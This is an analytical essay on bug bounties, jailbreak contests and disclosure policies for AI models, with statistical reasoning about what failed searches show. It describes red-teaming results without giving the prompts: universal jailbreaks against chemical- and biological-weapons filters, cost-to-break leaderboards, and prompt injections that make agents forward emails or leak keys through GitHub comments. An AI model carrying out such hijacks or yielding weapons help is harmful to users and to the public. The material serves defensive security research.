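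This suggests that an AI developer who invites more people to attack the same chatbot may mainly get more duplicate reports of the same jailbreaks. Splitting them among different products or types of harm would waste less effort.

Duplicate reports show how easily other people could find a flaw, and they can help estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose two independent teams each find 20 flaws, and 16 are the same. Each team found 80% of the flaws the other found. If each also found about 80% of all the flaws, there are about 25 in total, and the teams have already found 24 of them. The estimate is too low if both teams look in the same obvious places, as bounty hunters tend to. Even so, a company that discards its duplicates loses one of the few signs of how thorough the search has been.

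### What bounty hunters say they want

In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 56 bounty hunters to list everything that influenced them, which produced 54 factors. Another 159 rated the importance of each factor, and 24 people gave interviews. The team ranked the factors by comparing them in pairs and counting only which one each person had rated higher, because the step from "very" to "extremely" important may not be the same size as other steps on the scale. Each factor gets a score from these comparisons. If money scores 3 and reputation scores 1, a hunter has a 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%, chance of rating money higher.

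Rewards and the chance to learn ranked as the most important benefits. Reputation was among the least important, which fits poorly with Sridhar and Ng's account, where it is one of the main reasons hackers are insensitive to price. Public credit may therefore replace less of a cash reward than the race model implies.

A low elasticity shows that extra pay produces few extra bugs, but hunters may still care a great deal about money and stop searching without it. A full-time student who searches on Sunday afternoons, for example, may do it only for the money, yet have no more time to offer and lack the skill to find harder bugs.

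Scope matters most when hunters choose between programs, partly because a wide scope improves their chances of finding something. Their main complaint is poor communication, including slow replies and disputes over how serious a bug is. They also value legal safe harbor. Wider scope, faster replies and legal protection might therefore attract more searching than a modest pay rise. Wider scope and faster replies would also reduce the risk of unpaid work.

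The study recorded stated preferences, and people may describe their motives inaccurately. No participant had to choose between an actual pay rise and a faster reply. The team probably recruited most of the 159 participants by directly messaging hunters with a recent public bug report, so people who had given up in frustration had less chance to take part.

### What criminals pay

Bounty programs also compete with illegal buyers, at least for finders who would consider selling to criminals. Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, spent about six months building a credible identity to get into a Russian-language criminal forum, then examined its trade from July 2010 to April 2017. Working attacks cost between $150 and $8,000, similar to or above what legitimate bounty programs paid for vulnerabilities. New attacks appeared more slowly than people often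 assume, although sellers were getting faster at adding selected ones and prices were rising.

The comparison with bounties isn't exact. Most of the attacks exploited vulnerabilities that were already public, and buyers used them against people who hadn't updated their software, whereas a bounty usually pays for a vulnerability that is still secret. A criminal seller can also sell or rent the same attack to many customers, while a bounty pays once, so the two kinds of seller may earn very different amounts even at similar prices. Allodi did not cover attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker. Wang and colleagues note that specialist brokers tend to offer far more than bounty programs for such flaws, but only for a small selection of them.

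Illegal demand may draw reports away from bounty programs. In the HackerOne data, financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in most other industries, and criminals can easily make money from a flaw in a bank's systems. But banks may just have better security, and Sridhar and Ng couldn't separate the two explanations. Neither study supports the idea that a developer must outbid criminals for every flaw. Many finders would never sell to a criminal, and selling on the forum Allodi studied required an established identity and the trust of its administrators.

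### How far this applies to AI models

All these figures come from conventional software, and the detailed results on price come from one unusually rich and well-known company. Jailbreaks are also harder to count than software bugs. If an AI developer doubled its rewards and received twice as many jailbreak reports, someone would have to decide how many were distinct before calculating an elasticity, because a finder could respond to the higher reward by splitting one technique into ten reports.

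The pay rise at Google also came before capable AI bug-finding tools. If such a tool lets one specialist search ten products in the time it once took to search one, supply could respond much more strongly to price, or grow without any change in price. The number of newcomers to Google's program grew in 2025, but Wang and colleagues can't tell whether the cause was a delayed effect of the rewards or better AI tools. Katie Moussouris, who set up early bounty programs at Microsoft and for the US government, told Computer Weekly that AI has brought more poor reports, and also more legitimate ones than response teams can handle. Platforms have also introduced new participation rules, so an elasticity measured in 2024 may not predict how many people would respond to the same reward now.

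The study contains one early sign of how bounty hunters respond to AI products. In 2025 Google added AI products to its abuse program, one of the study's two comparison programs. High-merit bugs in the comparison programs increased that year, and most of the additional bugs were in the AI products.

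## Prize contests and standing bounties on AI models

Records from ordinary bounty programs show how many flaws people reported, but seldom how many people searched or for how long. Contests on AI models can record both, because participants usually work on the organizer's system, which can log every message. This makes contests useful for studying how much a developer should conclude from a search that finds no flaws.

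### Two early contests with open questions

Twitter accepted entries to its bias bounty from July 30 to August 6, 2021. Tech Brew (2021) reported that participants got the code behind the image-cropping algorithm. According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, the hardest part was writing scoring rules precise enough to compare entries but broad enough to cover many kinds of harm. The rules assigned different point values to different harms, and judges also graded each participant's explanation of why the approach mattered.

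The winner showed that the algorithm favored slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned faces. The runner-up found that it rarely focused on people with white hair in group pictures, and the third-place entrant found that it favored English over Arabic script in memes. Several entries reported similar harms, which suggests some of the biases were easy to find.

Twitter had already begun removing automatic cropping in May, so there was little left to repair, but other companies used similar algorithms and could learn from the published findings. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the experiment but called the algorithm relatively unimportant. Anyone could already have tested it by posting pictures from a dummy account, but nobody outside Twitter could test the algorithm that orders users' timelines this way. The five winners shared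 $7,000.

OpenAI's 2022 contest asked the public for feedback on ChatGPT. A third of the score depended on whether an entry helped OpenAI understand harms in ordinary use, a third on novelty, and the rest on ideas for collecting feedback from more kinds of people. OpenAI gave 20 of the 1,500 entries $500 each in credits for its models, according to Rethink Priorities. The prizes averaged less than $7 in credits per entry, which is unlikely to attract anyone with specialist skills.

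The researcher who thought the contest taught OpenAI little mainly blamed its setup. This is one person's opinion, and outsiders can't check it without the entries. Familiar examples can still be useful, because counting them shows which failures people run into most often. But a contest with 20 small prizes and an open-ended question is an inefficient way for the public to produce such a count.

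### Anthropic's tests of a safeguard

Anthropic asked the much narrower question of whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak against its classifiers, which are filters that screen what users send to a model and what the model sends back. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests.

In the first, participants had two months to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind a prototype of the filters. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that drew detailed answers to all ten. There were 183 active participants, defined as people who sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found a universal jailbreak.

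The prototype also refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. Anthropic built a more practical version, which let through 4.4% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, compared with 86% for Claude without the filters. From February 3 to 10, 2025, anyone could try to get this version to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons.

Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants or teams did so on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. The other two combined several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic had advertised prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 but decided to reward all four, for a total of $55,000.

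The figures usually given for this challenge, 339 participants and about 3,700 hours, cover only people who got an answer to at least one question. In total, 13,960 users tried it and spent more than 10,000 hours on it.

Participants had two advantages over a real attacker. They learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week and did not act against people who repeatedly set them off. The grader made some mistakes, such as refusing to assess about 1% of submissions, but Anthropic estimated that a corrected grader would have changed only 0.26% of the outcomes.

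### What finding nothing means

Suppose participants find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is

P(no finds) = e^(−rT)

The chance of finding nothing falls to 5% when the expected number of breaks, rT, is about 3. Finding nothing in 3,000 hours therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one break per 1,000 hours. A safeguard that people could break once every 1,500 hours on average would have a 14% chance of surviving the test.

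The public challenge produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If the prototype had the same true rate, a 3,000-hour test would have found none 44% of the time. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about 11,100 hours without a universal jailbreak. The prototype's result therefore gives little reason to think it was stronger than the version broken in the public challenge.

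A single success doesn't establish the rate precisely either. One find in 3,700 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate anywhere from about one per 660 hours to one per 146,000 hours. Adding the two tests together would also be wrong, because they used different versions of the safeguard and different questions, and Anthropic had different rules for whose hours to count.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. All four full passes in the public challenge came on the last two of its seven days. If each had been equally likely to come on any day, the chance of this would have been less than 1%. Participants probably learned as they went, and Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day. If the challenge had ended after five days, Anthropic would have reported another perfect result. The 183 people in the first test spent an average of about 16 hours each, so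 an attacker who keeps going for 200 hours may do much better than the formula predicts.

The testers' skill also matters. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which measures a safeguard by how long its team needs to break it. Over six months, the time for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. The institute didn't test Anthropic's prototype under the contest's rules, so the figures aren't directly comparable. They still suggest that an hour from an expert team can be worth many hours from a crowd, a difference that the 3,000-hour total doesn't show.

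In 2026 Anthropic reported that testers had spent more than 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts against a newer set of filters. They found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. By the same formula, this result rules out only universal jailbreak rates above about one per 570 hours. If the true rate were still one per 3,700 hours, a test of this length would find no universal jailbreak 63% of the time.

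Anthropic has better evidence that the new filters are an improvement. The rate of one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is the lowest it has measured for any of its methods, although that rate is based on a single vulnerability. The filters also refused only 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of real traffic, so the low rate didn't come from refusing nearly everything.

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a smaller contest that invited the public to email an AI assistant and make it reveal a secret file. More than 6,000 emails failed, which would probably put the chance of success per email below one in 2,000 if the attempts had been independent and realistic.

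They were neither. The assistant processed emails in batches at first, so a few obvious attacks made it more suspicious of the rest. By about the 500th email, it had described the messages in its notes as a probable security exercise. An assistant on alert after hundreds of attacks may be harder to fool than one that receives a single malicious email on an ordinary day. The assistant also had instructions not to reply, which created an extra obstacle for participants and gave them little feedback. The result is mildly encouraging about the model, Claude Opus 4.6, but doesn't support a figure like one in 2,000.

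### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, has run public contests since September 2024 on a platform called Arena. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 19 contests on 147 models, with more than $1 million in prizes, or about $53,000 per contest.

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, says in Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026) that participants in the first contest broke some open-source models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but he says skilled participants could usually break them within about a day.

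Gray Swan relaunched Arena on October 20, 2026, with its largest contest so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for hijacking AI agents through prompt injection. New scenarios appeared each week until November 2. Gray Swan does not appear to have published the results yet.

These attacks take more technical skill than tricking a chatbot. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, but Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to test the leading models. Arena's online community has about 15,000 members, and he said it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep them engaged. A drop in successful attacks between 2024 and 2026 could therefore reflect a shortage of skilled participants as well as better safeguards.

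Gray Swan has published results for a later contest that ran from November 16 to 27 and covered 24 models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These success rates are more useful than a list of winners because they also count failed attempts.

Even at the lowest rate, a determined attacker has a good chance of succeeding. If every attempt had an independent 0.3% chance, about 230 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success, and 1,000 would give a 95% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, since a person whose idea has failed 50 times may be no closer to succeeding. A successful attempt also isn't necessarily a universal jailbreak, so these rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

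Gray Swan reuses attacks from its contests to test new models, so a contest can keep producing evidence after it ends. But old attacks may miss weaknesses that appear only in a new model. Gray Swan also works for some of the companies whose models it ranks. Testing the models anonymously and publishing its methods reduce this conflict of interest but don't remove it.

### Cost to break as a measure of security

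Counts of hours or attempts are hard to compare across companies. FAR.AI, Adam Gleave's organization, instead estimates how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It published its first leaderboard in July 2026.

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced tester had put together. They first tried each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If a combination worked on at least half of a domain's requests, they tried it on 24 more, and they tested those that passed on all 72 requests in that domain. They counted a combination as universal if it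 worked on at least 75% of the 72.

The cost to break is roughly the price of one attempt, times the number of attempts each combination needs, times the number of combinations an attacker would try before succeeding. It includes model usage fees but not the attacker's time or the work of building FAR.AI's tools.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
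| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The gap between the top and bottom pairs is too large to be due to chance. When Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions, the dollar amounts changed but the models stayed in the same order. The table helps customers choose among these four models, and it shows a developer near the bottom that competitors already block attacks that work on its own model.

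The dollar amounts are less reliable. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, cyber was Grok's weakest domain, at $24. Timm and colleagues also made a more elaborate estimate, which discounts near-duplicates and includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. That estimate puts Grok's cyber domain at $206, the most expensive of the four domains in which they found any universal jailbreaks. The choice of method therefore changes which of a model's safeguards looks weakest, but not the ranking of models.

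The launch post also overstates the result by describing a $58 attack as drawing harmful information from Grok in every domain. The $58 figure is for a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and the team found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

For the two strongest models, the $14,000 figure comes from the same reasoning as the limit of one per 1,000 hours. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, up to about 0.3% of all combinations could still work. With more than 100 million possible combinations, that could be 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The calculation also bounds only the average cost. If the average were exactly $14,000, an attacker searching at random would have about a 63% chance of succeeding before spending that much.

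In the single-domain estimates, the lower limit is $14,200 wherever the search found nothing, whether the model is Claude or Grok. This figure reflects how far the team searched, so it can't show which of the stronger safeguards is best.

The software that scored the answers also missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people checked. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% score needed to qualify. In biology the software missed a third, so even a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67% and fail to qualify. The misses can't have been that even, because ten biological jailbreaks qualified on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of universal biological jailbreaks on the four newer models is weaker evidence that they resist such jailbreaks than it looks. The errors probably don't explain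 the gap between companies, since people found no successful jailbreaks among 200 randomly chosen answers from earlier Claude and GPT models.

The leaderboard leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, which are more expensive but often work better against strong safeguards. The team tested only chat models, not agents, and didn't check whether the answers were accurate enough to help anyone cause harm. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to rate jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. Under this proposal, a $3,000 jailbreak that yields a working weapon design would rank above a $300 one that yields textbook chemistry, whereas ranking by cost to break alone would reverse the order.

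A developer could also score perfectly by refusing every request, so tests have to measure a safeguard's usefulness as well as its strength, as Anthropic's experience with its prototype showed. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a new safety index on December 1, tests both by checking whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. It measures how often refusals hold up under common attacks, but not the cost of breaking them.

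In November, Gray Swan used its own collection of jailbreaks to test GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, successors to models on FAR.AI's leaderboard. A single attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's model and a 5.7% chance from Google's. Google's model is still the weaker of the two, by a factor of about four on this measure. The results don't show whether the gap has narrowed since July, because a break rate can't be compared directly with a cost to break.

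### How contests compare with standing bounties

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* has no closing date. It pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of questions about biological threats. Accepted applicants get free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced model with the current safeguards.

Contests have a mixed record of finding new problems. OpenAI's contest produced mostly familiar examples, while Twitter's uncovered biases against groups that the company's own study hadn't covered. A standing bounty that pays only for new methods should produce more novel findings.

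Paying for each successful attack gives people a reason to repeat whatever works, and a larger collection of attacks isn't necessarily more useful. Zorz's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which one automated tool found 7,132 successful attacks and another found 4,282. Researchers trained a model to resist each collection, then tested both models with new attacks on 40 difficult tasks. The attacks succeeded on as many as 19 tasks against the model trained on the larger collection, and on at most 11 against the other. The researchers think the larger collection contained many rewordings of the same few tricks. The test was small and involved no human participants.

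The main difference in coverage between contests and standing bounties is time. A contest concentrates many people on one version of a system, which makes it easier to interpret a failure to find anything, but the result goes out of date when the developer changes the system. A standing bounty follows the system as it changes and gives people a place to report methods they discover months later. Both cover only what the organizer asks about. Eight questions on chemical weapons reveal little about safeguards against cyberattacks, and Grok's results show how much one model's safeguards can differ between domains.

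A contest is easier to budget for than a standing bounty. Anthropic's public challenge cost $55,000 in prizes, or about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours participants spent, and the company knew roughly how much staff time it would need and when. A standing bounty pays nothing until somebody succeeds, but staff have to be ready to assess reports all year. Both rely on unpaid searching, which may be acceptable to people who attack chatbots for fun but becomes harder to sustain as the work demands more skill.

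A prize contest or standing bounty can waste money if many jailbreaks can still be found cheaply. FAR.AI's random search cost $278 for each universal jailbreak it found in Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer in that position would do better to run such a search itself and fix what it finds before offering outsiders $25,000 for a universal jailbreak.

For outsiders who want to judge a system's security, the biggest weakness of Anthropic's standing bounty is that its public page gives no totals for participants, hours, attempts or payments. Participants use a dedicated copy of the model, so Anthropic could probably count their attempts and publish the total for each version without revealing any jailbreaks.

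## What AI companies agree to hear about and pay for

Contest participants look for what the organizer asks about, and bounty hunters mostly look for what a company says it will accept. A company's written policy therefore strongly influences what outsiders report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that build AI products.

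The researchers took the companies from the product lists of Gartner, a technology research firm, in nine categories such as model providers, coding assistants and data science platforms. Using these lists helped them avoid companies that use "AI" mainly as a marketing word. For each company, they searched bounty platforms, the standard files where websites list a security contact, and ordinary search results, then checked the company's own site. They found 168 policies or contact notes.

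Forty-eight of the companies mentioned AI flaws. The team split the relevant passages into 422 units of text and labeled each by theme, such as the reason for an exclusion. Two researchers independently labeled the same 100 units and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The team also used archived pages to trace 205 changes to the AI passages up to August 2025.

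### Most companies don't mention AI flaws

Of the 264 companies, 36% had no public way to report a vulnerability. Another 40% ran a bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 8% gave only a contact address. Only 18% mentioned AI risks. Among companies that provide models, only 8% had no channel and about half mentioned AI risks. Among data science platforms, 68% had no channel, though those products may be harder for attackers to reach than a public chatbot.

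Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three profiles:

- The 46 proactive companies explain how to report at least some AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively invite such reports. Another 29 simply add AI products or attacks to their existing lists, and eight send AI reports to a separate channel that pays nothing.
- The 115 silent companies accept vulnerability reports but don't mention AI.
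- The 103 restrictive companies are the 96 with no channel and seven that refuse AI reports outright.

A company may act on a report of an AI flaw even if its policy doesn't mention such flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, doesn't mention them in its policy but has fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run their own code. However, a researcher can't know before doing the work whether such a company will act on the report.

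Among companies that mentioned AI flaws, the team counted 94 cases in which a company put a kind of flaw in scope and 46 in which a company put one out of scope. The table shows some of the most common kinds.

| Kind of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to data the user shouldn't see | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its secrets) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 |
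| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Companies nearly always accept reports of flaws that break a familiar security rule, and are least willing to accept reports of jailbreaks and hallucinations. The sample is small, however. If two of the eight companies that excluded jailbreaks had accepted them, the acceptance rate for jailbreaks would have been 45% instead of 27%.

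Only 33 bounty programs published what they would pay for AI flaws. Twenty used the same price scale as for other vulnerabilities. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. Those that paid more often did so because they counted their AI products as core assets. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the most severe conventional flaw.

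### Reasons for exclusion

The most common reason for excluding a flaw, given by eight companies, was that it had no clear effect on security. Seven said the behavior was expected of a language model. Five cited results that nobody could reproduce consistently, four considered the risk low, and two said they couldn't patch the flaw. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

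These reasons are convincing for hallucinations. Every developer knows that its model sometimes makes false statements, so a bounty for examples would mostly buy information it already has. Piao and colleagues add that nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct an abusive letter. In their view, part of what is new about AI is that people expect its makers to prevent more kinds of harm.

Google's argument about the user's own session is weaker. It holds when someone gets a chatbot to be rude, but a person who gets instructions for a weapon can harm people who never used the product. The difficulty of fixing a flaw is also a poor reason to refuse a report, because the developer could still add a filter, restrict access or warn customers. Google and OpenAI seem to accept some of these objections. The phrase about abuse risks in the study's title comes from Google's explanation of why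 it has a separate channel for such reports. OpenAI offers rewards for some jailbreaks through private programs.

Piao and colleagues also asked whether companies accept reports of the problems that occur in practice. They took 1,130 incidents through 2024 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and matched 320 of them to companies in the study. For comparison with research, they screened 359 papers from four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024 and kept 260.

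Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation another 15%, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. Academic researchers and companies such as Microsoft and Meta gave a lot of attention to model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err), though these two problems accounted for less than 10% of the incidents.

The companies' priorities may still be right, because the database relies heavily on news reports. A chatbot's offensive answer makes a better news story than the theft of a model, which the owner may never notice or may deal with quietly. Companies also don't need to offer a bounty to learn about an incident that newspapers have already covered. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies track safety problems and share the data with outside researchers, but they don't argue for paying for such reports.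 That seems right for common failures, where the useful information is how often they happen.

The study also found that companies were slow to update their policies. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company in the study explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay may be shorter, since companies could have accepted these reports under general rules.

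### Where OpenAI drew the line

The largest developers have changed their policies since the study. Piao and colleagues counted OpenAI among the eight companies that accepted reports of AI flaws but did not pay for them. In mid-2024, OpenAI told researchers to report problems with its models through a feedback form. It promised them safe harbor but normally did not pay them, although it might reward some academic research. Its March 2026 safety bounty pays for some reports that the older rules excluded.

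OpenAI accepts three broad groups of flaws. The first covers agents that an attacker can hijack, or that take other harmful actions. The second covers leaks of OpenAI's own secrets, including information about how its models reason. The third covers ways around its account controls, such as evading a ban. The table applies these rules to some invented findings.

| Finding | Where it belongs |
| --- | --- |
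| A web page makes the browsing agent forward a user's emails in 15 of 20 attempts | Safety bounty |
| A banned user can reliably get back in | Safety bounty |
| One customer can open another's files | Security bounty |
| A prompt makes ChatGPT write insults | Neither |
| One prompt unlocks detailed answers about biological weapons | A private program, if one is open |

The requirement that an attack work at least half the time applies to the first finding. Fifteen successes in 20 attempts are good evidence that an attack meets this requirement, because one with a true success rate of 50% would do that well only about 2% of the time. Twelve successes are much weaker evidence, because the same attack would do that well about 25% of the time. The rule spares OpenAI from investigating flukes, but it also gives someone whose attack works 30% of the time a reason to keep it private and improve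 it while users remain exposed. A smaller reward for less reliable attacks would reduce that problem.

The program's rules also require clear steps that would fix the flaw. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it wants to reward bug fixes and can't pay for "general product improvements". The requirement excludes complaints that nobody could act on, but it also excludes flaws that nobody knows how to fix, which are among the most important for a customer deciding whether to trust the system. An outsider may also struggle to propose a fix without seeing how the product works.

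OpenAI's bug bounty for abuse and safety risks, announced in March, pays up to $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI pays far more for conventional vulnerabilities. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company raised the rewards in its security bounty in November 2026. A critical flaw in a core product can now earn a base reward of $30,000, and an exceptional one can earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses, which is about 23 times the safety maximum.

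A researcher who can find both kinds of flaw will probably look for security vulnerabilities, or try to present an agent hijack as one. OpenAI's private programs pay better than its safety bounty. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), a predecessor of the GPT-5.5 contest, offered the same top prize of $25,000, and $10,000 to the first team that got all the answers with several prompts. OpenAI is evidently willing to pay for jailbreaks when it chooses the subject and the participants.

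### One form for several recipients

A researcher whose finding is in scope somewhere still has to work out where to send it. *FLARE-AI*, by Longpre and colleagues, compares 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security coordinators and incident databases. Only three allow anonymous reports, while nine offer a path to public disclosure and eight have a process for coordinating with other organizations. Those eight include security channels at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but having such a process doesn't mean that a company warns its competitors.

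Forms for reporting flaws range from seven fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd page to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a nonprofit's project on attacks against AI. A researcher who finds a flaw that affects several companies may have to answer much the same questions on each form.

Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including nine people from AI developers. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail. Some security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the team fixed the problems these researchers ran into, such as a missing "unknown" option.

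The resulting form begins with three yes-or-no questions. Two cover whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it on purpose. The answers sort reports into four types. For example, a flaw that has caused no harm yet but has an obvious use for attackers is classed as a vulnerability report. The third question covers child sexual abuse material. If the reporter answers yes, the form blocks the normal submission and directs them to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may itself be a crime.

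The rest of the form depends on these answers. It has up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory. When the reporter names the affected models, the software suggests their developers, along with relevant coordinators and databases. It then sends the same machine-readable report to each recipient the reporter chooses. A researcher whose jailbreak works on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could therefore notify all three developers and CERT/CC with one submission. Reporters can also download the report and send it themselves, in which case the system stores nothing.

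Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. It leaves each company's scope unchanged, so one developer may accept the jailbreak while the other two reject it. It also makes sending a worthless report to a dozen companies as easy as sending a good one. Still, the form removes a real obstacle with little effort, though it doesn't settle who should pay the researcher.

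### When five companies share a flaw

Suppose a researcher has a jailbreak that works on models from five companies. Each company would gain $40,000 from blocking it, and the researcher wants $30,000 for the method. Together the companies would gain $200,000, so the purchase is worthwhile. But if one company buys the method and repairs its model, the others may learn the method from the researcher or from a published account of the repair, so each would prefer to let another company pay.

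Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose the companies decide at the same time, without consulting one another, and each pays with probability q. A company that pays gains $10,000 for certain. One that waits gains $40,000 if at least one of the other four pays. The two choices are equally attractive when

40,000 × [1 − (1 − q)⁴] = 10,000

which makes q about 7%. The chance that nobody pays is (1 − q)⁵, or about 70%. If the flaw had affected only one company, that company would have bought the method. And if the researcher wanted $50,000, no company would pay alone, although the method would still be worth four times its price to the group.

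The calculation assumes that the companies are alike. If one had many more users and everyone knew it would pay, the others could safely wait and all five models would get the repair. The calculation also assumes that the information spreads. If buyers make researchers sign non-disclosure agreements, companies are more willing to buy because they have no reason to wait for another company to pay. But companies that don't buy may not learn that the flaw exists, which leaves more users exposed.

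SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes how comments on the code-sharing site GitHub could hijack AI agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft-owned GitHub and steal passwords and keys. Security engineer Aonan Guan demonstrated the attack with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. All three companies paid bounties, though two were small. Anthropic paid $100, GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed amount, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

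Each of these companies paid for the report rather than leaving that to the others, probably because each had its own product to fix. But none of them published an advisory, so people using older versions didn't know they were at risk, and makers of similar agents had to rely on Guan's own publication for a warning. A market for shared flaws needs somebody to pass on warnings as well as pay for reports.

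### A joint fund, a coordinator or a public buyer

With a joint fund, the five companies in the example would pay $6,000 each and gain $34,000. But a company would do even better by staying out while the other four paid. The fund could encourage companies to join by warning its members first, but this would punish a non-member's users for a decision they didn't make.

The Internet Bug Bounty shows that joint funding can last for years. Software companies had funded it since 2012, and it had awarded more than $1.5 million, 80% for discoveries and 20% for repairs, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. It then stopped taking submissions because AI had made flaws easier to find and the balance between finding and fixing needed to change. Node.js, a widely used open-source project that had relied on the fund since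 2016, had to pause its own bounty, according to its announcement, *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. When a shared fund stops paying, many projects can lose their rewards at once. AI developers would have a stronger motive to keep such a fund going, since it would protect their own products, but they would also have to agree on how severe each jailbreak is.

A coordinator such as CERT/CC could warn all five companies for little more than the cost of its staff's time. This works well when a researcher has already found a flaw and mainly wants it repaired, but it gives researchers less reason to spend a month looking for another. Mozilla's 0DIN both runs a bounty for AI flaws and coordinates with the affected companies, but someone still has to fund the rewards. Longpre and colleagues also found that AI researchers are less aware of the established coordinators than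 software security experts are.

A public buyer would pay the $30,000 from government money and tell all five companies. This is close to the arrangement that performed best in Kannan and Telang's model when few people volunteered reports. A public buyer is most useful when outsiders would bear much of the harm, because the companies' own bounties are then likely to be too small.

The developers might respond by cutting their own bounties and leaving taxpayers to pay for testing their products. A levy on AI developers would deal with this, and would in effect create a joint fund that no company could avoid. Researchers might also worry that the government would exploit a flaw instead of reporting it, since governments buy attacks, as Miller's $50,000 sale showed. A law requiring the government to warn the affected companies promptly would help.

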